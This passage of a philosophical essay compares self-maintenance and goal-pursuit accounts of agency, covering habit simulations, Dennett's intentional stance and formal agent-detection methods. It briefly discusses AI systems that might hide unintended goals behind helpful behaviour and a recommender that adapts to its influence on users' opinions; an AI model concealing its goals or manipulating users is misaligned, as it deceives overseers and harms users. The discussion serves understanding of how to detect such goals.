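Barandiaran's *Autonomy and Enactivism* (2017) says that theorists have too often reduced autonomy to autopoiesis. He thinks autonomy is the wider idea and can explain what makes something a cognitive subject as well as what makes it alive. Huffermann (2025), in *Living is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, reaches a similar position by starting with life. He argues that even the simplest living thing must be an agent that makes sense of its surroundings, but that nothing in a full description of this kind of agency restricts it to biological individuals.

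Huffermann's argument also shows that whether life is sufficient for agency depends on what we mean by life. If a living thing must regulate its exchanges with the world, then of course every living thing is an agent. If life requires only self-production, Di Paolo's cell, which drifts towards death without responding, is alive but isn't an agent.

### How a habit keeps itself going

A habit is the most developed example of autonomy without a metabolism of its own. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, compare habits to the trails that people make across grass. Walkers wear down the grass, which makes the trail easier to follow, so more walkers take it and wear it down further. The grass keeps growing back, so the trail lasts only as long as enough people use it.

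Suppose a woman takes out her phone whenever she sits down on a bus. Each time, the connections in her nervous system that led her to do it get stronger, which makes her more likely to do it on the next bus. The connections weaken with disuse, so the habit lasts only if she repeats it often enough to make up for the weakening. This minimum rate is a viability condition, set by how quickly the connections fade and how much each repetition restores them, rather than by anyone's choice.

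The habit therefore has the circular form that enactivists look for in a cell, because the behaviour and the connections depend on each other. The habit also depends on the environment, as a cell depends on food. If she loses her phone, she can't repeat the behaviour, and the connections start to fade. Enactivists use the term "sensorimotor autonomy" for this self-maintenance of a pattern of sensing and moving.

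The idea that repetition strengthens a habit is much older. The psychologist Edward Thorndike made it a law of learning, and behaviourists later reduced habit to the probability that a given stimulus triggers a given response. Egbert and Barandiaran add the idea that the whole loop persists, including the body and the surroundings.

### Robots that form habits

Egbert and Barandiaran simulated simple robots to test whether such loops could form and last. A robot's sensor readings and motor speeds at a given moment make up its sensorimotor state. As the robot moves, its controller records nodes, each of which stores a state, how that state was changing, and a weight. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before and pull the robot towards states it has already recorded. Closer and heavier nodes have more influence.

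The weight *w* of each node changes at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*c*

where *c* measures how close the robot's present state is to the one stored in the node. It is 1 for an exact match and drops almost to 0 a short distance away. So every node loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and a node that the robot is revisiting gains up to ten. Suppose the robot exactly matches a node's state for 100 out of every 1,000 units of time and is far from it otherwise. The node gains 1,000 and loses 1,000, so it holds steady. If the robot never comes back, then after 1,000 units of time the node has about 15% of the influence it had when it was new.

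In the simplest experiment, the robot could move only forwards and backwards along a line, and its one sensor detected a light. For 20 units of time a separate program drove it back and forth on one side of the light. Then the program switched off and the nodes took control. The robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and distance from the light. When the experimenters moved it back to its starting point, it soon returned to the same pattern. This shows that the controller can copy a behaviour, but the training and test together were too short to show that the behaviour keeps itself going, since the nodes would hardly have faded by then.

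A longer experiment tested this with a robot that now had two wheels and two light sensors and moved in a square arena. Some robots received 100 units of training in heading straight for the light, some in wiggling towards it, and others in steering away from it. Every 50 units the experimenters moved the robot to a random place. The robots kept approaching or avoiding the light in the style they had learned for longer than unvisited nodes would have remained effective. The behaviour returned the robots to the states where its nodes were, which kept the nodes strong enough to produce the behaviour.

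Egbert and Barandiaran then removed the training. They gave a robot 5,000 nodes generated by random walks through its possible states and dropped it into the arena repeatedly. It settled into a handful of repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five types. One was a rounded-square path around the light. Each pattern kept the robot within a fixed range of distances from the light, so the patterns depended on the environment as well as on the random starting nodes. Other robots developed habits that kept them away from the light. Some habits also undermined themselves. One robot's tight loops brought it slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached states where other nodes took over.

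The experiments show that a rule of strengthening by repetition is enough to produce patterns that last because they are performed, without a reward signal or a designer who picks the patterns. They don't show that real habits work this way, because the rule was an assumption of the model. The simulation also doesn't contain a real habit by the enactivists' own standard, because the −1 in the equation is the kind of programmed decay that, as Di Paolo and Thompson objected, puts nothing at risk. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their model has no thermodynamics.

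They left open whether one habit is enough for agency or whether it takes a set of habits that regulate one another. In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 definition of agency to self-maintaining structures that formed in the same kind of simulation, rather than to the robot as a whole. He argued that some of these structures count as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist.

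He then compared this adaptation with two kinds of bacterial chemotaxis, one that works independently of metabolism and one that metabolism drives. This is the right comparison because it bears on whether a habit responds to its own condition. For a habit to match the metabolism-driven kind, its weakening would have to change the behaviour in a way that tended to save the habit. The 2014 equations don't provide for this directly. A fading node loses influence to its neighbours, and nothing makes the robot repeat a habit more because it is fading. Any adaptation has to come from how the nodes, the body and the environment happen to fit together, which is closer to the metabolism-independent chemotaxis of *E. coli*.

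### Does a habit make itself?

A cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, but the woman on the bus doesn't grow new fingers or neurons by checking her phone. Her body made the ones she has, and would have made them without the habit, so it is unclear in what sense the habit produces itself.

In the simulation, the habit produces its own parts fairly literally. The controller adds new nodes wherever the existing ones have become too sparse or too weak, so as old nodes fade, the robot's behaviour adds new ones along the same path. This is much like the 1974 simulation of autopoiesis, in which new links replaced the ones that decayed. In a real nervous system, repeated behaviour mostly changes the strength of connections that the body supplies and keeps alive, so the habit arranges its parts but doesn't produce them.

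Supporters of sensorimotor autonomy can say that this is enough. Autonomy requires only that the processes enable one another, so a habit doesn't have to manufacture anything, and a cell doesn't make its atoms either. But the comparison with atoms helps them less than it seems to. A cell turns sugar into membrane that would not otherwise exist, whereas a habit is a self-maintaining pattern in neurons and muscles that another process maintains.

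Some repeated behaviour also fails the test of precariousness. Suppose a man drives to work every day along the only road there is. The repetition strengthens the connections involved, but if they faded he would still take that road, because there is no other, so the behaviour is supported from outside. His driving is a self-sustaining habit only if, given a choice of roads, he takes this one because he has taken it before.

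The extension might also count too many things as agents. The trail across the grass has the same loop as the habit, because walking maintains the trail, the trail attracts walkers, and without them it disappears. If closure and precariousness were enough, the trail would be an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde can exclude it because it does nothing to regulate its interaction with walkers. When fewer people come, it can't make itself easier to find. But then a habit must regulate its own interactions to count as an agent, and the evidence is weakest on this point. Egbert and Barandiaran suggest that some habits may be only mildly adaptive while others reorganise themselves to survive large changes, but they left the question to future work.

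### People with machines, and groups

Tomczyk asks whether a person together with a device, or a group of people, could be an agent in the enactive sense. Neither is a living organism, though each has living parts.

Tomczyk's account of people with devices draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the body. When someone works out a problem with a computer program, each step the person takes affects what the program does next, and its output affects the person's next step. Tomczyk thinks that the two form a single system, which sets its own boundary, is the source of its own activity, and pursues something of value to it. She grants that the human part is what fulfils these conditions, but thinks it doesn't matter where in the system the initiative comes from.

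She defends drawing the boundary so widely with Fred Cummins's argument about a kitten warmed by its mother. The warmth comes from outside if we treat the kitten alone as the system, but from inside if we treat the cat family as the system, and Cummins sees no reason to deny that the family is an agent. But moving the boundary doesn't by itself create a network whose parts depend on one another. The kitten depends on its mother for warmth, but she would survive without the kitten. Similarly, the computer and its user each keep going without the other. Unless each helps to sustain the other, it is simpler to say that a person is acting with a tool.

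Groups are a better case, because people in a group do sustain it by responding to one another. Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo give the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Each person's step prompts the other's, and the encounter continues although both want it to end. Tomczyk borrows another example, a queue, from the sociologist Dave Elder-Vass. People in a queue keep to its order because everyone else does, and no one person can impose that order on the rest.

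John Mingers has objected that a group doesn't produce its members. Parents and biology do that. People can also leave a group when they like or belong to several at once, so it is hard to see how they could mark its boundary. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid such problems by saying that a social system consists of communications rather than people. A question leads to an answer, which leads to another question, and so the system produces its own parts. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explained how communications arise from the people who make them.

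Tomczyk concludes that extended systems and some groups can be autonomous agents even though they aren't alive as wholes. She adds that it is their living members that fulfil the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. She thinks agency could emerge from processes other than those responsible for life, such as the language that holds a group together, and she doesn't rule out an artificial agent in the future.

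Her examples may show that an agent doesn't have to be an organism, but they can't show that agency is possible without life, because living people do the acting in every one of them. Human habits can't show it either, since they exist only in living bodies. The simulated habits have no living parts, but they aren't really precarious. So the claim that something with no life in it could be an agent rests on the wording of the definition, and nobody has yet produced an example.

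### The cost of each answer

If Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno are right, the norms for everything a person does must come from her metabolism, however indirectly. A hunger striker is hard to explain on this view. She acts deliberately and can succeed or fail, but her standard for success requires her to starve. Supporters of the metabolic view could say that she can act because she is alive, while her aim comes from somewhere else. But they would then be conceding that metabolism doesn't supply all of an agent's norms, and would need to explain why it must supply any.

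They would also have to say that a robot, however flexibly it behaved, could never act unless it built and repaired itself. They may be willing to accept this. Barandiaran doubts that present machines are autonomous, since they need people to design them and keep them running.

If Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde are right, a single body can contain several self-maintaining systems whose needs conflict. A smoking habit maintains itself by causing the smoker to smoke, which damages the lungs the habit depends on. The next cigarette is a failure by the body's norms but a success by the habit's, so Barandiaran and his colleagues need a way to decide which norms belong to the smoker. Requiring an agent to have a whole network of habits would make it easier to say that a single habit is part of an agent and not an agent itself, but networks of habits can also conflict with the body.

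They also can't dismiss a machine merely because it isn't alive. Suppose an engineer built Egbert and Barandiaran's robot with physical connections that really decayed unless the robot's behaviour renewed them. Its habits would then disappear if it stopped acting on them. The robot would still get its electricity from outside, but a human habit also gets its energy from a body it didn't make. Anyone who accepts human habits as autonomous would need another reason to reject the robot's.

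## The view that an agent is whatever pursues goals

Under the goal-pursuit criterion, a robot is an agent if supposing that it has a goal explains and predicts its behaviour well. An observer can judge this by watching what the robot does, without finding out whether its connections really decay. If the supposition succeeds, the observer also knows what the robot is trying to do.

We can test for goal pursuit without looking inside the thing we are testing. Someone who has never dissected a wasp can find out whether it is pursuing the jam by moving the jam and seeing whether the wasp follows it. To apply the self-maintenance criterion, she would have to interfere with the processes inside the wasp to learn which of them keep the others going. The goal-pursuit test also doesn't depend on what a thing is made of, so it applies to a firm that changes its prices to raise its profits, and to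 a computer program.

The goal-pursuit criterion is also more useful for explaining what a particular agent is doing. Suppose a man has been standing outside a shop for an hour, and the shopkeeper wants to know whether he is waiting for a friend or planning to rob her. His metabolism is much the same either way. The criterion also makes it easy to explain the hunger striker, who was hard to explain if all norms come from metabolism. She is refusing food to win a concession.

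### Dennett's three stances

Dennett built his account of the mind around prediction. He thinks we can predict what something will do by taking one of three stances towards it. Someone who takes the **physical stance** works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, as we would to predict the path of a rock sliding down a slope. In principle this works for everything, including people, but the calculation is usually far too long. Someone who takes the **design stance** ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. We can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it has springs or a chip inside, though the prediction fails if the clock is broken.

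Someone who takes the **intentional stance** toward something treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. We do this constantly with other people, usually without noticing.

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a human competing with a Martian who can predict everything by physics. They watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one holding a bottle. The Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating the movements of an enormous number of particles, so the human's success looks like magic to him. The prediction would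 still come true if the husband took a different route or bought the wine at a different shop. Dennett concludes that there is a real pattern in what people do, and that someone who knew only the physics would miss it.

Dennett places his view between two others. A realist thinks that whether someone has a particular belief is like whether she has a particular virus, an objective fact about what is inside her that other people can only guess at. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether she has style or talent. Dennett agrees with the realist that belief is an objective matter, but thinks the relevant facts are patterns in behaviour that are visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance. He says that if we can predict a system's behaviour reliably and in many different circumstances by taking that stance, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and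 there is no further question about whether it *really* has beliefs and desires.

Dennett's view that being an agent of this kind consists in being predictable from the intentional stance is much bolder than the claim that the stance is useful. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) more cautiously claims that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is at least good evidence that it is one. This allows for a system that is usefully treated as an agent but isn't one, which Dennett's view rules out.

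Dennett has to stop the claim from covering everything, since we can describe any object as rational if we choose its beliefs and desires to suit. For example, we could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would explain why it stands still. Dennett replies that the lectern isn't a believer, because we already knew it would stand still and attributing beliefs to it doesn't help us predict what it does. Something counts as a believer only if the intentional stance lets us predict its behaviour better than we easily could without it. He applies this test generously, to a chess computer and even, at the limit, to a thermostat, but he doesn't say how to measure the improvement.

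### Comparing goals with rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They define a device as a rule that uses the system's past inputs and outputs, but no goals, to give a probability for each possible next output. They describe an agent by a utility function and an environment, and assume that it usually picks the action with the highest expected total future utility, with later utility counting for less. They allow both devices and agents to make errors.

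An observer using their method lists some possible rules and some possible goals and assigns each a prior probability, which is how likely she thinks it is before she has seen the system do anything. She gives half of the total to the rules and half to the goals. She then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

*G* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the listed goals according to their priors. *D* is the same average for the listed rules. The two halves cancel, so they don't appear in the formula.

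Suppose a small robot can move left or right. In each of ten trials a lamp lights up, five times on the left and five times on the right, and the robot moves towards the lamp every time. The observer assumes that, whichever explanation is true, the robot makes an error one time in ten. She considers these explanations:

| Explanation | Kind | Moves it fits | Probability of all ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
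| Seeks the lamp | Goal | 10 of 10 | 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35 |
| Turns to the lit side | Rule | 10 of 10 | 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35 |
| Always goes left | Rule | 5 of 10 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, about 0.000006 |

"Seeks the lamp" and "always goes left" fit equally well when the lamp is on the left. Each time it is on the right, the robot's move has a probability of 0.9 if it seeks the lamp and 0.1 if it always goes left, a factor of nine. After five such trials, the factor is 9⁵, or 59,049, in favour of "seeks the lamp". Orseau and colleagues average over all possible error rates instead of fixing one in advance. Doing that here reduces the factor to 252, because a robot that tries to go left but errs half the time could produce these moves fairly easily.

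"Seeks the lamp" and "turns to the lit side" fit the robot's behavior equally well however many such trials the observer runs, so her conclusion depends on her prior. Suppose she lists two goals, reaching the lamp and avoiding it, and gives each a prior probability of a quarter. She also lists the four simple rules that connect the lit side to a direction, and gives each an eighth. The lamp goal starts with twice the probability of the lit-side rule, so she ends up about two-thirds sure that the robot is an agent. If she adds two more goals, being on the left and being on the right, each goal's prior falls to an eighth and she ends up only half sure, even though the robot behaves the same way.

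She can do better by changing the trials. Suppose she puts a barrier in front of the lamp, so that the robot must first move away from the lit side to get round it. Each time the robot does so, the goal explanation gains a factor of nine over the original rule, and after three such trials it is 729 times more likely. She could save the rule by adding an instruction about barriers, but she would need another instruction for the next obstacle, while the goal would stay as short as it was. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about the move-proposing network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network reacts to the position without searching ahead, but a full mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

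### Testing the method

Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle along various paths and calculated whether a goal or a rule explained each path better. Each goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each rule could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it.

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the goals were about 940 times more likely than the rules to have produced the path. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, the goals were still about 98,000 times more likely, because the route was too complicated for the rules to reproduce easily. When it ran in circles, the rules were more than 200 million times more likely. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. At first this looked like a device, but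 when Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation became far more likely.

Other results are less informative. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither kind of explanation fitted well. The method only compares the two kinds, so it favours one even when both fit badly. When the triangle followed the walls, the rules were again much more likely. Orseau and colleagues suggest that people might be tempted to say it "wants to avoid walls", but that a simple rule about turning makes this unnecessary. But avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals compared, so the experiment doesn't show how well that goal would have fitted.

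These choices about what to list matter a great deal, so Orseau and colleagues also considered listing every rule that a computer could follow. The observer gives a rule that takes *n* bits to write down a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. But a computer can work out the best way to reach a goal, so any agent is also a device, whose rule consists of a general planning program and a description of the goal. The agent explanation can therefore be better than the device explanation by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the planning program.

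Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. This creates the opposite problem: almost everything may look like an agent, because the agents' planning is not penalised. They propose to correct for this by giving goals a lower prior. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the answer depend on how heavily the observer penalises planning. They accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

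### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to this approach. First, in a very simple setting, such as a single choice between left and right, any rule is already so short that a goal can't make the description shorter. The tie in the lamp example is a case of this. Second, Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, it does an ideal job of stopping the water, so the method might count it as an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

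Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock in a pipe would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues think this captures Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons.

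Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. So it should go right. Now suppose experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to learn about the change. They can also change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Then it should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that simply goes right won't change in either case.

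The same kind of experiment can distinguish an agent's goals from its means of achieving them. Suppose experimenters give the mouse the same chance of getting the cheese wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will then stop adjusting to changes in the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it eats. If it keeps adjusting, it must care about its position for some other reason. Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label some variables as decisions and others as the goals those decisions serve.

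This distinguishes the two explanations in the lamp example. The observer can swap the robot's motors, so that trying to go left takes it right, and give it time to learn. If the robot follows the rule "turn to the lit side", it will keep trying to turn that way and move away from the lamp. If it seeks the lamp, it will learn to turn the other way.

Kenton and colleagues also apply the method to a program that recommends content to people. Some researchers had proposed rewarding such a program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the user's opinions. But if programmers build the model from data on how people responded to past recommendations, a change in how recommendations affect opinions will change the predictions, and so the program's behaviour. The program is then adapting to its own influence on people, even though nobody included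 opinions in its goal. The goal-pursuit criterion attracts people who worry about AI systems because it provides this kind of information. They want to know what a system will try to bring about, and knowing whether it maintains itself wouldn't tell them.

### What the adaptation test leaves out

The algorithm provably gives the right answer only under strong assumptions. The experimenter must be able to change how each variable depends on the others and make sure the agent can respond to the change. The agent must always choose the action with the highest expected utility and break ties in the same way. The algorithm groups together decisions that serve the same goal, so it classifies the decisions of a person and a robot who share a goal as those of one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that a better grouping rule will tell the two apart. The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter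 includes, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency in general is relative to such choices.

Systems that learned or evolved a fixed response are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues discuss programs trained by reinforcement, which learn to repeat whatever earns them a reward. Once training stops, such a program usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so by itself it isn't an agent on their definition, but the program and its training process together are. They see this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their direction from the process that made them. But this is an unexpected place to locate the agent, since someone playing against a finished game program wants to know what that program will do next, after its training has ended.

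By the same reasoning, *E. coli* might not count as an agent. Suppose a cell were in a liquid where swimming towards an attractant led it to poison. If it kept swimming the same way, it would fail the test, although it would pass if we counted the evolutionary process that produced it as part of the system. Bacterial species that stop swimming towards an attractant when they can't metabolise it do better on the test. Enactivists take this behaviour as evidence that the cells respond to their own norms, and it is also roughly what Kenton and colleagues would look for in an agent.

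*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm can give different answers for essentially the same causal model, depending on whether the modeller includes separate variables for how the other variables behave. It also objects to a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measuring how accurately someone can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal. A robot that reaches the lamp in seven trials out of ten could then be somewhat goal-directed, and one that always reaches it more so. This is closer to Dennett's view that believers differ from thermostats only in degree.

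### Some goal fits every behaviour

Both methods assume that goal-pursuing systems behave differently from other systems in some detectable way. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) question this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They treat a system as a box that produces an output and receives an input at each moment, and suppose that an observer knows exactly how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. She then looks for beliefs and a goal that would make its behaviour ideal, by describing an imaginary world in which an event called "success" sometimes occurs. The system's behaviour is ideal for that world if no other behaviour gives a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

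McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that for any deterministic system, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same circumstances, there is some imaginary world in which its behaviour is the only ideal one. Their proof shows how to build that world. For a robot that always turns to the lit side, it is a world with a three-in-four chance of success at every step, as long as the robot has always turned to the lit side. If the robot ever turns to the dark side, success becomes impossible from then on.

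A robot that never makes a wrong turn is certain to succeed eventually, and its chance of not having succeeded after five steps is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. A robot that makes a wrong turn at the first step has a one-in-four chance of never succeeding. Any other departure also creates some risk of failure, so turning to the lit side is the only ideal behaviour. The observer can use the same method for a robot that always goes left, or for a rock. Each behaves exactly as a rational agent would if it believed that doing anything else would ruin its chances of success. The same is true of Dennett's lectern, but here there is a proof that such a description is available for every deterministic system.

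The result for systems that behave randomly is weaker. If a robot tosses a coin to decide between two courses of action, its chance of success is an average of theirs, so tossing the coin can't be better than both. It can still be as good as anything else in a world where every behaviour succeeds equally often. Random behaviour can be better than any fixed behaviour when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether she has passed any. If she always takes an exit, she will leave too early, and if she never does, she will miss the second one. If she continues with probability *p* at each exit, her chance of success is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at one in four, when *p* is a half, so tossing a coin is her only ideal behaviour.

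Their framework also shows why an observer can't use behaviour to infer a system's beliefs and goals separately. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of having succeeded at its last attempt but can't tell whether it did. If it did succeed, action A will bring a second success, and if it didn't, action B will bring the first. A system that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, because A works only if it has already succeeded. An observer who thought it wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly conclude from this choice that it believed it had probably failed.

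McGregor and colleagues call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents from their behaviour. It rules out the idea that only agents behave as though they had goals, but goals may still explain some systems much better than others, which is what Dennett relies on when he says that the lectern isn't a believer. McGregor and colleagues expect that it would rarely be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it believes it must do exactly what it does. But they admit that their framework provides no way to tell which of the possible interpretations is better, and they suspect that an answer will involve the limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

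Orseau and colleagues deal with trivial goals by giving long or complicated goals a low prior. Kenton and colleagues exclude them by deciding in advance which variables might be the goal, which rules out treating a rock as aiming to lie exactly where it is. Both methods require the observer to contribute something besides the behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong if the observer contributes a general preference for simpler explanations, since scientists in every field rely on one. It is more plausible if the observer has to choose the list of possible goals.

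An observer could also look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo, in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), give a formal way to check whether a system's internal states change as a rational agent's beliefs would given new information, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This is a stronger requirement than producing the right outputs and gives up some of the advantage of judging from outside, but it may be needed for systems that could have a reason to hide their goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend might behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals, in which case its behaviour would fit a good goal and a bad one equally well.

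Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a related result that covers organisms. An observer picks a set of good states, and a system counts as a good regulator if, from some starting points, it keeps itself or its surroundings within that set indefinitely. They show that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. The good states can be temperatures of a room or of an animal's own body. So people who hold the goal-pursuit view can describe self-maintenance as one goal among many that a system might have, while denying that every agent must have it.

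### Coherent preferences

Some versions of the view require more than a goal. They require that an agent's preferences fit together, so that a single utility function can represent all of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on the theory of games, worked out when this is possible. They considered preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed conditions that writers now usually list as four:

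- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B.

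If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved a similar result that derives the probabilities from the chooser's preferences among acts instead of taking them as given.

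The usual argument for transitivity is that without it a person can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. She starts with juice, swaps it for coffee, then the coffee for tea, and then the tea for juice. She has the drink she started with and is three pence poorer. It is hard to say which drink she is trying to get, which makes coherence look like part of having a goal.

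Most decision theorists treat the conditions as standards for a *rational* agent, so they would call her irrational without denying that she is an agent. Coherence is a requirement for agency in economic models that define agents as maximisers of utility. Kenton and colleagues assume it in the proof that their algorithm works. They also cite Richard Ngo, a writer on AI safety, who in 2020 listed coherence among the marks of a goal-directed system, along with others such as planning and flexibility. They note, however, that he has a much stronger kind of agency in mind than theirs. Davidson gave the coherence requirement a philosophical basis. He thought we couldn't interpret a creature as having beliefs and desires at all unless they were largely consistent with one another. Neither his view nor Dennett's assumption that intentional systems are rational requires perfect coherence.

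"Coherence" can also have a weaker meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria for AI agents, describes a test of a system's intentionality that includes coherence, meaning that the system's reasoning is rational and internally consistent. A system could reason consistently about each task and still have circular preferences.

Strict coherence excludes too much, because people often violate it. The French economist Maurice Allais described a famous case in 1953. Suppose you can have a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. Now suppose you can have an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million. Many of the same people take the chance of five million. Let the utility of getting nothing be 0, and write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities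 of the two prizes. The first choice implies that

*u*(1) > 0.1*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1), so 0.11*u*(1) > 0.1*u*(5)

The second choice implies that 0.1*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1). No utility function can satisfy both this inequality and the one implied by the first choice. It would be absurd to conclude that these people aren't agents, so anyone who requires agents to be coherent has to allow for some departures from coherence.

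Firms have a similar problem. Suppose three directors vote on which of three cities to expand into. One ranks them Paris, Rome, Vienna; another ranks them Rome, Vienna, Paris; and the third ranks them Vienna, Paris, Rome. Majorities then prefer Paris to Rome, Rome to Vienna, and Vienna to Paris. Each director's preferences are coherent but the board's aren't, although the firm may still be easy to predict by treating it as pursuing profit.

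The coherence requirement can also exclude too little, for the same reason that McGregor and colleagues could find a goal for a rock. The person who keeps swapping drinks looks incoherent only if the outcomes are tea, coffee and juice. If "juice, just after giving up tea" counts as a different outcome from "juice", she may have coherent preferences about which drink to have after which. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't say how finely to divide the outcomes, and it takes preferences as given, while an observer sees only behaviour. McGregor and colleagues point out that the observer can't infer someone's preferences from his choices without knowing his beliefs, or his beliefs without knowing what he values. To use coherence as a test, the observer first has to decide which differences between outcomes the agent could reasonably care about.

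## Why thermostats and chess engines divide the two views

A thermostat is a convenient test for both criteria because it does so little that an observer has almost nothing to interpret. A chess engine does far more but, like the thermostat, does nothing to keep itself in existence. Philosophers have argued more about the thermostat, although the engine separates the two criteria more sharply.

### What the thermostat passes and fails

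The thermostat does badly on the self-maintenance criterion. Whoever installs or studies it decides whether "the thermostat" means the box on the wall or the box together with the heater and the wiring. Its parts don't form a network of processes that keep one another going, since the sensor and switch can last for years in a drawer. Whoever turns the dial sets its norm. If the owner lowers the setting from 20 degrees to 15, a 15-degree room changes from a failure to a success, but the thermostat itself is no better or worse off.

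It is less clear whether the thermostat meets the condition of interactional asymmetry. It does change how the heater and the room interact, since closing the switch lets heat flow into the room. But Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for the other two conditions. If someone else has to say which parts make up the thermostat, then it is the source of the switching only in a sense that depends on that person's decision.

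*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* applies a version of the same conditions to its main example, the thermostat, and reaches a different result. This version requires a boundary but lets the observer choose it. Once she has drawn one, she can count the thermostat as the source of its switching, as having a goal, and as adjusting its output to meet that goal. She can even treat a broken thermostat that always heats the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. The thermostat can pass only because this version does not require the system to set its own boundary, the requirement that made the original conditions a test of self-maintenance.

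The goal-pursuit criterion leaves a tie between two explanations of the thermostat's behaviour. One is that it wants the room to be at about 20 degrees. The other is that it follows a rule, switching the heater on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. If someone opens a window in winter, both predict that the heater will run for longer, and on a hot day both predict that it will stay off. As with the robot and the lamp, more observation won't decide between them. An observer who favours shorter explanations will probably prefer the rule, because it doesn't mention beliefs or planning.

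She can break the tie by replacing the heater with a cooler, an example from Kenton and colleagues. If she does this in winter, the thermostat turns the cooler on when the room falls to 19.5 degrees. The room then gets colder, so the temperature never reaches 20.5 and the cooler never turns off. In summer, the thermostat keeps the cooler off just when it would help. In the simple feedback equation, the swap changes the sign of the correction. With *k* = 0.5, the error now grows by half at each step instead of halving.

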